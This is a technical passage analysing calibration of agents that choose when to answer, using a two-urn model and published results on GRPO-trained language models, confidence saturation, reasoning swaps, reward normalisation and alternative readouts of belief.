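A trained network has no direct access to p. It has to estimate the lead from its memory, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose it answers whenever it estimates a lead of 3. When the true lead is 2, overestimating it by one triggers an answer, but underestimating it by one only leads to another draw, so only the overestimates appear among the recorded answers. If half the histories that the network estimates as a lead of 3 are really a lead of 2, its accuracy is 0.886, the average of 0.927 and 0.845, but its confidence is still 0.927.

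The errors need not be biased in either direction. Suppose each reading of the lead is one too high 10% of the time and one too low 10% of the time. Then about 15% of answers come at a true lead of 2, and only 6% at a true lead of 4.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An agent that stops at a bound is closer to the case in Marks (2013), *The Satisficer's Curse*, where someone accepts an option because its estimate passes a threshold. The bias can be large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one unit, with unbiased measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Measurements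 high enough for the system to accept the change overstate its effect by about 1.53 units on average.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule before choosing. The exact posterior is not subject to the optimizer's curse because it already includes this adjustment, which allows for the chance that strong-looking evidence is luck.

A belief can be calibrated at every fixed step and still be overconfident at commitment. Suppose an agent remembers only its last two draws and answers when they match. After any fixed number of draws, two matching balls indicate the right urn 84.5% of the time, so a confidence of 0.845 is calibrated. But if the agent answers on its third draw, the first two balls must have differed, or it would have stopped earlier. The true lead is then only 1 and p is 0.70, but the agent's confidence is still 0.845 because it has forgotten that it did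 not stop earlier. The same is true of every answer after an odd number of draws. These make up about 27% of the answers, so the agent's overall accuracy is 0.806.

A low calibration error over all steps therefore does not guarantee a low error at commitment. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) likewise states that accuracy must be measured at the steps where the system exits, in its case a system that takes up to four looks at an image. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) fits separate corrections for confidence in the middle of a run and confidence in the delivered answer.

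Existing results suggest that the problem occurs in practice, although they rarely separate the effect of selection from other causes. *LEV* (2026) studies models that can repeat a computation several times before answering, and stops them early when their confidence is high. When one model stopped after a single pass, 94.8% of its answers were correct on the data used to set the threshold but only 78.9% on new data, at almost the same confidence. Some of that drop could come from differences between the two sets of questions. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), a reasoning model stopped when its confidence in a trial answer passed a threshold. On a set of olympiad problems, failure rates stayed high at every threshold from 0.93 to 0.97.

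### A wrong model of the signals

An agent can also be overconfident because it overestimates how reliable its signals are. Suppose it reads every lead correctly but treats each signal as 80% reliable when it is only 70% reliable. It multiplies the odds by 4 for each step of the lead, when it should multiply them by 7/3. At a lead of 2, it gives its answer a probability of 16/17, or 0.941, but the true probability is 0.845.

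The error also makes the agent stop too soon. If the signals were 80% reliable, as the agent believes, and each draw carried a penalty of 0.05, stopping at a lead of 2 would earn 0.735 on average, compared with 0.727 for waiting until a lead of 3. The agent therefore answers at a lead of 2, while the best agent waits for a lead of 3 and is still less confident when it answers.

In a record of commitments, this agent looks like one with a noisy memory, since both are less accurate than their confidence implies. An evaluator can tell them apart by choosing when they answer. After a single draw, the agent with the wrong signal model believes 0.80 when the truth is 0.70, so it is overconfident even when the evaluator sets the timing. The agent that remembers two draws is perfectly calibrated if the evaluator fixes the number of draws at two or more, so its error comes entirely from choosing when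 to answer. The first agent needs a better estimate of signal reliability, and the second needs a better memory.

### One filled bin

Good stopping makes calibration harder to evaluate because the agent answers with the same confidence every time. The best agent in the two-urn task always answers at a lead of 3, so the exact posterior of its answer is always 0.927. *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control* (2025) finds the same pattern when evidence arrives continuously. Under the best rule, the posterior always stops at one of two values, one as far from 0 as the other is from 1. In both cases, a reliability diagram of the agent's confidence has only one filled bin.

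Replacing the agent's confidence with the constant 0.927 would give an ECE of zero, apart from sampling noise, and a Brier score of 0.068, the best possible with this evidence. The constant could not separate right answers from wrong ones, but neither could the exact posterior, which is also 0.927 in every episode. No score calculated from these answers can show whether the agent's confidence responds to evidence.

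Researchers who study human decisions have a similar difficulty. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* focuses on tasks in which every trial has equally strong evidence, because these are the hardest for models of confidence to explain.

Policies that sample their actions sometimes stop a step early or late, which fills a few more bins. A well-trained agent rarely does this, so the evaluator would need a long time to collect enough of these answers.

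### Spreading out the answers

One way to fill more bins is to vary the per-draw penalty, because the best agent stops with less evidence when the penalty is higher. With the earlier penalties of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, it stops at leads of 2, 3 and 5, where p is 0.845, 0.927 and 0.986. For its stopping to change, the agent must have trained with varying penalties and must observe the current one.

The evaluator also has to check calibration separately for each penalty. If the three penalties are equally common, overall accuracy is 0.919, so a constant confidence of 0.927 has a pooled ECE of only 0.008. The gaps between confidence and accuracy for the individual penalties are 0.082, zero and 0.059, which average 0.047. An agent could still pass this test by learning one confidence for each penalty and ignoring the balls.

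Random deadlines close the loophole. Suppose the evaluator secretly sets a deadline of one, two, three or four draws, each equally likely, and makes the agent answer then if it has not already done so. The answers now come at four different leads:

| Lead when the agent answers | Share of answers | Exact posterior p | Gap for a constant confidence of 0.927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.500 | 0.427 |
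| 1 | 41% | 0.700 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.845 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.927 | 0 |

The exact posterior stays calibrated because the deadline is independent of the urn. The constant now has an ECE of 0.185. The deadline should be secret because an agent that knows it has only one draw left may change its stopping rule.

An evaluator can get a similar spread of probabilities by forcing the policy to answer at different points in its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues did this at 98,310 points, and the average probability of the action their agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Forcing answers only at the end would have missed most of that range.

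The evaluator should choose when to take the readout before the episode starts. Picking a random step from each finished episode can bias the measurement, because the episode's length depends on draws that the agent had not yet seen at that step. In the two-urn task, episodes in which the first ball points to the right urn tend to be shorter, so a random pick is more likely to land on their first step. At the first steps picked this way, the leading urn is right about 78% of the time, although p is 0.70, so a perfectly calibrated agent would look underconfident.

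Forced and voluntary answers also belong in separate tables, because the commit logits may be poorly trained in states where the agent never chooses to answer. Training with random deadlines would reduce this problem.

The last remedy is for the evaluator to split the existing answers by how long the agent took, which requires no new episodes. In the basic two-urn task, the best agent's accuracy is 92.7% whether it stops after 3 draws or 15, because p depends only on the lead. The split would reveal the miscalibration of the agent that remembers two draws, whose answers are calibrated after an even number of draws but overconfident by 0.145 after an odd number.

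Splitting by time is most informative when the strength of the evidence varies between episodes. In the mixture of ordinary and uninformative urns, a lead of 3 means a p of 0.755 after three draws but only 0.700 after nine, because a lead that builds slowly suggests that the urn is uninformative. The best bound can also change over time. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, the best policy for a task with the same mixture of signals requires a lead that starts at 4 and shrinks to zero by the 44th observation. With other mixtures, the bound can also rise or stay constant, according to *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*. In such tasks, the policy commits at many different values of p without the evaluator intervening.

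How confidence is expected to change with response time depends on who chooses when to stop. *A theory of decision-making using diffusion-to-bound models* describes confidence that falls with response time when the decision-maker chooses, and rises with it when the experimenter does. If an agent's accuracy falls in longer episodes but its confidence stays level, the agent has not accounted for what the delay implies about its chance of being correct.

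When two agents stop at different times, an evaluator with access to p can also compare them at the same level of evidence. Sin and colleagues did this after training an agent to wait. The trained agent had enough evidence for its answer in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on three benchmarks, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the original model. At the same level of evidence, the two were about equally accurate, so the training had improved when the agent answered but not how well it interpreted the evidence. A difference in pooled ECE between two such agents could likewise come entirely from when they answer.

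## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

The arithmetic for the two-urn task implies that an agent trained only to answer correctly will become almost certain of every answer. Researchers have come closest to testing this with language models. A model that ends its response with "Safe" or "B" commits to its answer in a single token, and an observer can use that token's probability as the model's confidence.

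In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The expected calibration error (ECE) was larger afterwards, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) recount in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. A before-and-after plot can't show which part of that training increased the error.

### Supervised training against GRPO

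Yaldiz and colleagues compared two training methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the correct answer token straight after the question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote out reasoning before it answered, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They used two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and two tests in which the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe", OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. The models trained on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation. The other two tests show how well the results carry over to questions from a different source. All figures in the table are percentages:

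| Test | Model | Before training: accuracy / ECE | Supervised: accuracy / ECE | GRPO: accuracy / ECE | GRPO error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.49 / 29.91 | 68.55 / 7.36 | 73.67 / 24.39 | 26.33 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 76.97 / 20.96 | 79.12 / 8.81 | 81.84 / 16.98 | 18.16 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.51 / 16.78 | 81.33 / 5.96 | 83.78 / 14.80 | 16.22 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.80 / 18.97 | 79.20 / 4.60 | 86.17 / 11.52 | 13.83 |
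| OpenBookQA | 4B | 88.40 / 10.67 | 89.80 / 4.76 | 92.79 / 6.74 | 7.21 |
| OpenBookQA | 8B | 91.60 / 7.22 | 91.80 / 4.29 | 94.39 / 4.88 | 5.61 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.20 / 16.17 | 83.73 / 3.52 | 87.80 / 12.20 | 12.20 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 74.07 / 24.29 | 87.54 / 5.26 | 88.98 / 11.00 | 11.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.78 / 17.33 | 88.08 / 3.91 | 88.81 / 10.68 | 11.19 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.89 / 22.97 | 76.00 / 11.93 | 79.78 / 20.22 | 20.22 |
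| XSTest | 4B | 80.89 / 18.18 | 86.22 / 8.26 | 87.78 / 12.21 | 12.22 |
| XSTest | 8B | 83.56 / 15.45 | 86.78 / 6.84 | 86.22 / 13.54 | 13.78 |

GRPO had higher accuracy than supervised training in 11 of the 12 rows, and its accuracy averaged about 3 points higher across all 12. Supervised training had lower ECE in every row.

The last column, which follows from the accuracies, indicates that this miscalibration is saturation. An agent that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. After GRPO, the 1.7B model's ECE equals its error rate on both OpenAI Moderation (12.20) and XSTest (20.22).

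The ECE and the error rate are within 2.4 points of each other in all 12 rows, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the confidence histograms show most answers bunched near 1. The match is looser for the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, where the ECE is 24.39 and the error rate is 26.33. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 98%. The gap would be about this size if one answer in twenty had a confidence of about 0.6 and the rest had a confidence of 1.

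GRPO also lowered the ECE in every row compared with the untrained model, but this apparent improvement in calibration can come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. On OpenAI Moderation, the 1.7B model's ECE fell by 3.97 points while its accuracy rose by 5.60 points, so under the same assumption its average confidence must have risen by about 1.6 points.

The GRPO models are trained with a reward and reason before answering, while the supervised models answer immediately. No GRPO model answers immediately, so the table can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward and how much from the reasoning.

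### Overconfidence before training

Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before fine-tuning them. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. The policies were therefore already close to saturation when GRPO began. The experiment shows that GRPO doesn't remove overconfidence, but it doesn't show that GRPO creates it.

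They argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and these models produced almost none with moderate confidence. More variety in confidence would not have helped by itself, because a right answer gets a reward of 1 whether its token had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. The reward therefore does not favor the calibrated response. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly argue in an appendix that even if the token started at a well-calibrated 0.7, each reward for a right answer would push it higher. They leave testing this on a calibrated starting model to future work.

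Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode off, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their Positive Calibration Error, which counts only overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Higher accuracy would normally reduce this error, so confidence must have grown faster than accuracy in the overconfident bins.

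Ma and colleagues calculate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in a response, not from one answer token, so their 0.98 is not a commit probability. But it is better evidence that GRPO itself can raise confidence than the Yaldiz results are.

### Copying the conclusion

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the answer token's probability of near 1, even when the answer is wrong, to the token being what they call an extraction step. By the time the model reaches it, the reasoning already supports one answer, and the model only has to copy that answer out. The token's probability then measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, but is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is right.

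To test this, they swapped the reasoning between questions. For example, if the model had labelled a message "Safe" with a confidence near 1, they replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led it to label a different message "Unsafe", then asked for the label again. In 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model switched to the label that the inserted reasoning supported. Its confidence in the new label was still close to 1.

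The swap is good evidence that the answer token depends mainly on the reasoning text. If the token's probability reflected a belief about the message, it should have fallen when the reasoning was about a different message. An observer therefore can't infer from a probability near 1 that the conclusion fits the question.

The swap does not prove that the model has no internal uncertainty. Yaldiz and colleagues assume that the mismatch increased it, but they didn't measure it, and it could exist in the network without affecting the answer token. The swap also doesn't prove that the original reasoning produced the original answer. A model could settle on an answer early, write reasoning to fit it, and still copy a different conclusion when someone inserts one. If the inserted reasoning ended by stating its conclusion, the model may have copied its answer from that sentence without using the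 argument before it.

An agent in the two-urn task could behave the same way if it kept a notebook. Suppose it writes "red is ahead, so the answer is A" and then names whichever urn appears in its last line. Its commit probability q would be close to 1 whether red led by one ball or by four. Any remaining uncertainty would be in what it chose to write.

### Uncertainty between responses

An observer can look for that uncertainty by sampling several responses to the same question. The model's overall probability of answering A is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

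P(A) = sum over possible reasoning texts of P(text) × q(text)

If q is always close to 0 or 1, the sum is about equal to the share of responses that end in A. A model that reaches A in seven out of ten responses gives A an overall probability of about 0.7, even if each of the ten answer tokens has a probability of 0.999.

Müller and colleagues compared four measures of confidence and found that only the agreement between sampled responses was well calibrated. The other measures included one based on the probabilities of the response's tokens and the number a model gave when asked how confident it was. The study used 685,000 long responses from 12 models to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses sampled for each prompt. Agreement fails as a measure when a model makes the same mistake every time, and measuring it multiplies the computation by the number of samples.

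Reinforcement learning can reduce this variety too. A reward for correct answers favours a single answer, because always giving the more likely answer earns more than probability matching. With enough training on uncertain questions, the share of responses giving that answer would saturate as well. Ma and colleagues argue that such a reward makes the best policy put all its probability on a single response, but their proof doesn't establish that much, because if several responses are correct, any division of probability between them earns the full reward.

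### Models that keep their doubt

Some models trained to reason do not put nearly all their probability on one answer token. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues asked up to 20 models to answer questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks with a single letter, then rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one. Models that had only learned to predict text were generally better calibrated than the versions trained to follow instructions, many of which put nearly all their probability on one letter. Mistral's models were an exception.

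Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter. The reasoning version of Qwen3 and two DeepSeek models kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as the corresponding text predictors or better. Müller and colleagues noticed that the gpt-oss models and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, while the others compared several.

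The Qwen3 result seems to conflict with the saturation that Yaldiz and colleagues found in the same model family. However, Müller and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter version and allowed up to 10,240 tokens of reasoning, while Yaldiz and colleagues used smaller models and limited each response to 256 tokens. A short response leaves little room to consider alternatives, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested the effect of length.

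Two of the other cases are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they look. The DeepSeek models were versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Magistral almost never finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off and inserted a sentence telling it to answer with one letter, which makes its result a forced readout. The developers' training settings are also unknown, so Müller and colleagues treat the link between training and calibration as a hypothesis.

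Commercial models can be partly saturated, giving many answers the maximum confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Among those questions, confidence can't be used to tell answers that are likely to be correct from doubtful ones.

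### When the decision forms

If the final token only copies a decision, an evaluator may learn more by reading the answer probabilities earlier in the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues did this in their grid experiment, where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The average forced probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 near the start of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

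The researchers defined the moment of commitment as the earliest reading after which the most probable move never changed again. The median was 0.49 of the way through the reasoning. The rise was nearly the same when the researchers used only readings taken before the first mention of a candidate move, so it did not come simply from the model repeating a move it had already written down. However, only 37% of decisions settled before that first mention. In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence that stated the final choice. The forced preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of them, typically by about 500 tokens.

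The most probable move changed six times on average before commitment. Even when a move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the most probable move would change again later. Commitment came later in longer reasoning, at a median position of 0.60 for the longest quarter of responses and 0.32 for the shortest.

These probabilities show how close the model is to a decision, not how likely the decision is to be right. In 76.7% of all the readings, the preferred move was one of the best available. To measure calibration, an evaluator would have to group the readings by probability and check how often the preferred move was one of the best in each group.

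Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning, with weaker effects than the swap by Yaldiz and colleagues. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The move that matched the transplanted reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the text, and the move that matched the visible grid received 0.13 to 0.17. The other two moves must have received roughly 0.1 each, so the visible grid added very little to the probability of its matching move.

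In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Forced probabilities therefore carry some information about how firm a preference is, but they are also easy to inflate. A sentence supporting the current favourite raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989 without adding any evidence about the grid.

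### Answers that come too early

Forcing a model to answer immediately can also make it look less capable than it is. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, stopped models at nine points in their reasoning. They then either added text to force a final answer, or let the model continue freely eight times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

After Qwen3-32B had written 10% of its reasoning on each of 500 mathematics problems, at least six of the eight free continuations were right for about 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was right for only 34%. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. The gap was largest for gpt-oss-120b, at 92.4% against 22.0%, and it generally shrank as the models wrote more of their reasoning.

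Wang and Zhu count an answer as recoverable once most free continuations reach it. By this definition, 52% to 88% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer was recoverable, depending on the model and the benchmark. They conclude that the answer is available in a model before the model can state it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a free continuation lets the model keep working on the problem. In the two-urn task, the best agent is right 70% of the time if it must answer after one draw, and 92.7% if it can continue. The 22.7-point gap comes from the later draws, not from knowledge the agent already had after the first. A language model that can solve a problem from the beginning will usually also solve it from the 10% mark. Wang and Zhu found that replacing 30% of the early text with random tokens lowered the success of free continuations by only 2.8 points. They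 take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but one would also expect this result if the model simply solved the problem again.

The prompt probably causes some of the forced failures. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, gpt-oss-120b's forced answers at the 10% mark were right 19% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

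An early forced probability is therefore best read as the model's confidence if it had to stop at that moment, with that prompt. A low value doesn't mean the model will be unsure when it finishes. Agreement between free continuations seems more useful for predicting the final answer. Among 2,912 cases of high agreement, the agreed answer was wrong in only 63.

### How GRPO's normalisation affects confidence

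Yaldiz et al. and Ma et al. both used GRPO, so their results could be specific to that algorithm rather than general to reinforcement learning. The obvious candidate is normalisation, in which GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* tests this step on questions whose outcomes are partly random. The model answers with a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so a good algorithm should produce a calibrated model.

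In the first experiment, a very simple model chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for simulated questions of 20 kinds, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real laboratory experiments. The comparison included PPO and RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group:

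| Training method | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Removing the division fixed the problem almost completely. The problem was not visible in accuracy, which was about 0.75 for all four methods on the simulated questions and 0.67 or 0.68 on the gene experiments. With ordinary GRPO, the simple model ended up outputting 0.01 or 0.99 every time. Its measured ECE of 0.239 is exactly the difference between a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.751, which again indicates saturation.

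An example shows how the division does this. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 0.7, and half the responses in a large group give 0.7 while the other half give 0.8. If the outcome is "yes", the responses that give 0.8 earn 0.134 more than those that give 0.7. If it is "no", they earn 0.405 less. Their average reward is therefore lower than that of the responses that give the true chance, by 0.028 (0.7 × 0.134 − 0.3 × 0.405 = −0.028).

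After the division, every response in the group has an advantage of either +1 or −1, whatever the original difference in reward. The response that gives 0.8 gets +1 when the outcome is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training now favours the overconfident answer because the division removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong.

According to *AlphaBet*, the division in general leaves the favoured probabilities unchanged only if the spread of scores within a group is the same for every possible outcome. *AlphaBet* therefore trains its forecasting agents without the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also trains its models without it. Removing the division added an average of 0.06 to the score for how faithfully a model's numbers express its uncertainty.

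When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation can't create a bias towards overconfidence. If a model answers A with probability q, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(q(1 − q)) whichever answer is true, so the division scales the updates equally in both cases. Even without the division, this reward favours a q of 0 or 1.

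*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that training with this reward ends with the model answering every question correctly, with or without the division. The division changes how much weight each question gets along the way. It doubles the size of the update when the model is right half the time, and makes it about ten times larger when the model is right 99% of the time. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and a fixed correct one, the probability of the wrong answer eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² after t updates with the division, and 1/t without it. Removing the division would therefore delay the saturation of an answer token trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but would not prevent it.

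## What miscalibration reveals about an agent

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 shows that an agent's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, but not why. The agent may have misjudged the evidence, or judged it correctly while its logits hide the judgement. It may answer at the wrong time, or work in conditions that differ from its training. These faults need different repairs, yet four agents in the two-urn task, one with each fault, have nearly the same ECE:

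| Agent | Fault | Lead when it answers | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | Treats 70% reliable signals as 78% reliable | 2 | 0.926 | 0.845 | 0.081 |
| Saturated | Logits hide a correct belief | 3 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.073 |
| Hasty | Answers a step too early | 2 | 0.927 | 0.845 | 0.082 |
| Relocated | Learned on 70% reliable signals, now gets 64% reliable ones | 3 | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.078 |

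The hasty agent learned to answer at a lead of 3 with a confidence of 0.927. Its developers then retrained only its stopping rule, to save draws, so it now answers at a lead of 2 with the same confidence. Answering early doesn't cause miscalibration by itself, because the exact posterior, p, stays calibrated under any stopping rule.

### Telling the faults apart

An evaluator with a simulator can start by comparing q with p, using forced readouts at several leads:

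| Lead for A | Exact posterior p | Misinformed agent's q | Saturated agent's q | Hasty agent's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.780 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.927 |

The misinformed agent's q rises with the evidence, but too fast, because each step in the lead adds 1.27 to its log odds when it should add 0.85. The q of the saturated and hasty agents is flat, so their commit logits contain no information about the strength of the evidence. The relocated agent's q equals the values of p in this table, but a simulator set to 64% reliability would give 0.640, 0.760 and 0.849.

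An agent with a flat q can still be tracking the evidence. The saturated agent waits for a lead of 3, so some part of its network must distinguish a lead of 3 from a lead of 2. An evaluator can learn more by changing the stakes while holding the evidence fixed. Suppose the evaluator forbids further draws and offers the agent a sure payment, s, for declining to name an urn. Naming the leading urn is worth 2p − 1 on average, so an agent acting on a belief of p should take the payment when s is above 2p − 1. If the agent switches at a payment of s, its implied belief is (1 + s)/2.

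At a lead of 3, the saturated agent should switch at a payment of 0.854, which implies a belief of 0.927 even though q is 1. An agent that was 99.9% sure would switch only at 0.998. At a lead of 2, the misinformed agent switches at 0.853 when it should switch at 0.690, so its mistake is in its belief and not just in its logits. The test only works if the agent trained with payments of different sizes and can see the current offer, because otherwise it may ignore the offer whatever it believes.

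*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that don't require the evaluator to know the payoffs. Language models were asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, then among patients with the same stated probability, the diagnosis should give no further information about who has the condition. The models' choices should also shift steadily towards a positive diagnosis as the probability rises. Both conditions hold for a broad class of agents, including softmax policies with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

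All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the first condition. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions about the patient by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models therefore used some information that was missing from their stated probabilities, though not much for the stronger models. Recalibration didn't fix this, because it gives the same new probability to every patient who had the same old one, so it can't restore a distinction that the old one omitted. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition.

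These results concern stated probabilities. Applying the first condition to q would be uninformative. The policy uses q to choose its answer, so the answer adds no information about the urn once an evaluator knows q, and even a saturated agent passes. Passing is also weak evidence when the condition is applied to stated probabilities, because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes.

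The evaluator can find a bad stopping rule by comparing the agent's stopping point with the best one. The misinformed and hasty agents both answer at a lead of 2, while the best agent waits for a lead of 3. If the evaluator makes them wait, the hasty agent's confidence matches its accuracy, but the misinformed agent is still overconfident by 0.051. The misinformed agent answers early because its belief is wrong, as did the earlier agent that overestimated its signals.

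This comparison can rank agents in the opposite order from the ECE. The saturated agent earns 0.534 on average, the most possible in this task, despite its ECE of 0.073. An agent that always answers after one draw, with q equal to p, has an ECE of zero but earns only 0.350 and is wrong 30% of the time.

Repeating the measurement at a different signal reliability can reveal that the environment has changed. The relocated agent becomes calibrated again when the reliability returns to 70%, and the misinformed agent becomes calibrated when it rises to 78%. The saturated agent stays miscalibrated at any reliability below 100%. The relocated and misinformed agents both assume the wrong reliability, but the relocated agent's assumption was correct during training, so its calibration error should disappear on its training tasks.

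A change in signal reliability can also make the stopping rule out of date. With 64% reliable signals, an agent earns 0.324 on average if it waits for a lead of 3 and 0.334 if it answers at a lead of 2. Recalibrating the relocated agent's confidence would fix its ECE but leave it drawing slightly too many signals.

### Other ways to read the belief

If the commit logits hide what the agent knows, another readout may recover it:

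| Readout | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commit logits | How strongly the policy prefers one answer to the other | Training for reward saturates them |
| Value estimate | The reward the agent will earn from this point | The policy may not use it |
| Activation probe | Information in the network's internal activity | The probe may find information that the policy ignores |
| Stated confidence | The confidence that the model reports in words or numbers | The report may reflect readiness to answer, not correctness |
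| Choices under different stakes | The belief that would explain the agent's behaviour | The agent must understand the stakes |

Some training methods, including PPO, also train a value estimate, which predicts the agent's future reward. With payoffs of +1 and −1, an agent that always names the leading urn has an expected reward at commitment of V = 2p − 1. An observer can therefore recover p:

p = (V + 1)/2

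If a right answer earns R and a wrong one loses L, the probability that the chosen answer is right is p = (V + L)/(R + L), where V is the agent's value estimate. When R and L are both 1, this becomes p = (V + 1)/2. At a lead of 3, V is 0.854, so p is 0.927. An error of 0.1 in V causes an error of only 0.05 in p. The formula works for the saturated agent because training fits its value estimate to how often its answers are right, even as its commit logits keep moving apart.

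The formula fails before the agent commits to an answer, because V then includes the penalties for later draws and the benefit of later evidence. At the start of an episode, the best agent's V is 0.534, so the formula gives 0.767 even though p is 0.5. The formula also needs adjusting if the agent samples its answers. At τ = 1 and a lead of 3, the agent sometimes names the less likely urn, so V is only 0.593 and the formula gives 0.796. Dividing V by 2q − 1 first restores the correct value of 0.927. Any entropy bonus or reward rescaling must also be removed from V before the formula is applied. Many language models are trained with GRPO, which doesn't train a value estimate, so this readout isn't available for them.

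An activation probe is a small classifier that an observer trains to predict something, such as which urn is in play, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not store it as p. Suppose the network stores the counts of red and blue balls separately. A probe could recover p exactly, even though two red balls and seven red with five blue give the same p but produce different internal states.

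Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a stricter test. They trained one mapping from the agent's internal states to the Bayes-optimal beliefs and another in the opposite direction. They checked whether the mapped states matched the real ones and led to the same reward. The network that stores separate counts would fail this test, because p does not determine the counts.

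The study compared ordinary agents with agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward. In a task with two slot-machine arms, the predictive agents' internal states were closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs. This advantage appeared across a range of tasks, even where both kinds of agent reached the best policy. In a harder task, where the agent had to give up some reward to learn which of ten arms gave the most, only the predictive agents succeeded.

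Good decisions are therefore poor evidence that an agent represents p in a simple form. The tasks included versions of the tiger problem with different listening accuracies, so the method suits agents that choose when to commit. However, because the method compares internal states and rewards, it would not detect a policy that represents p correctly and then pushes its commit logits too far apart.

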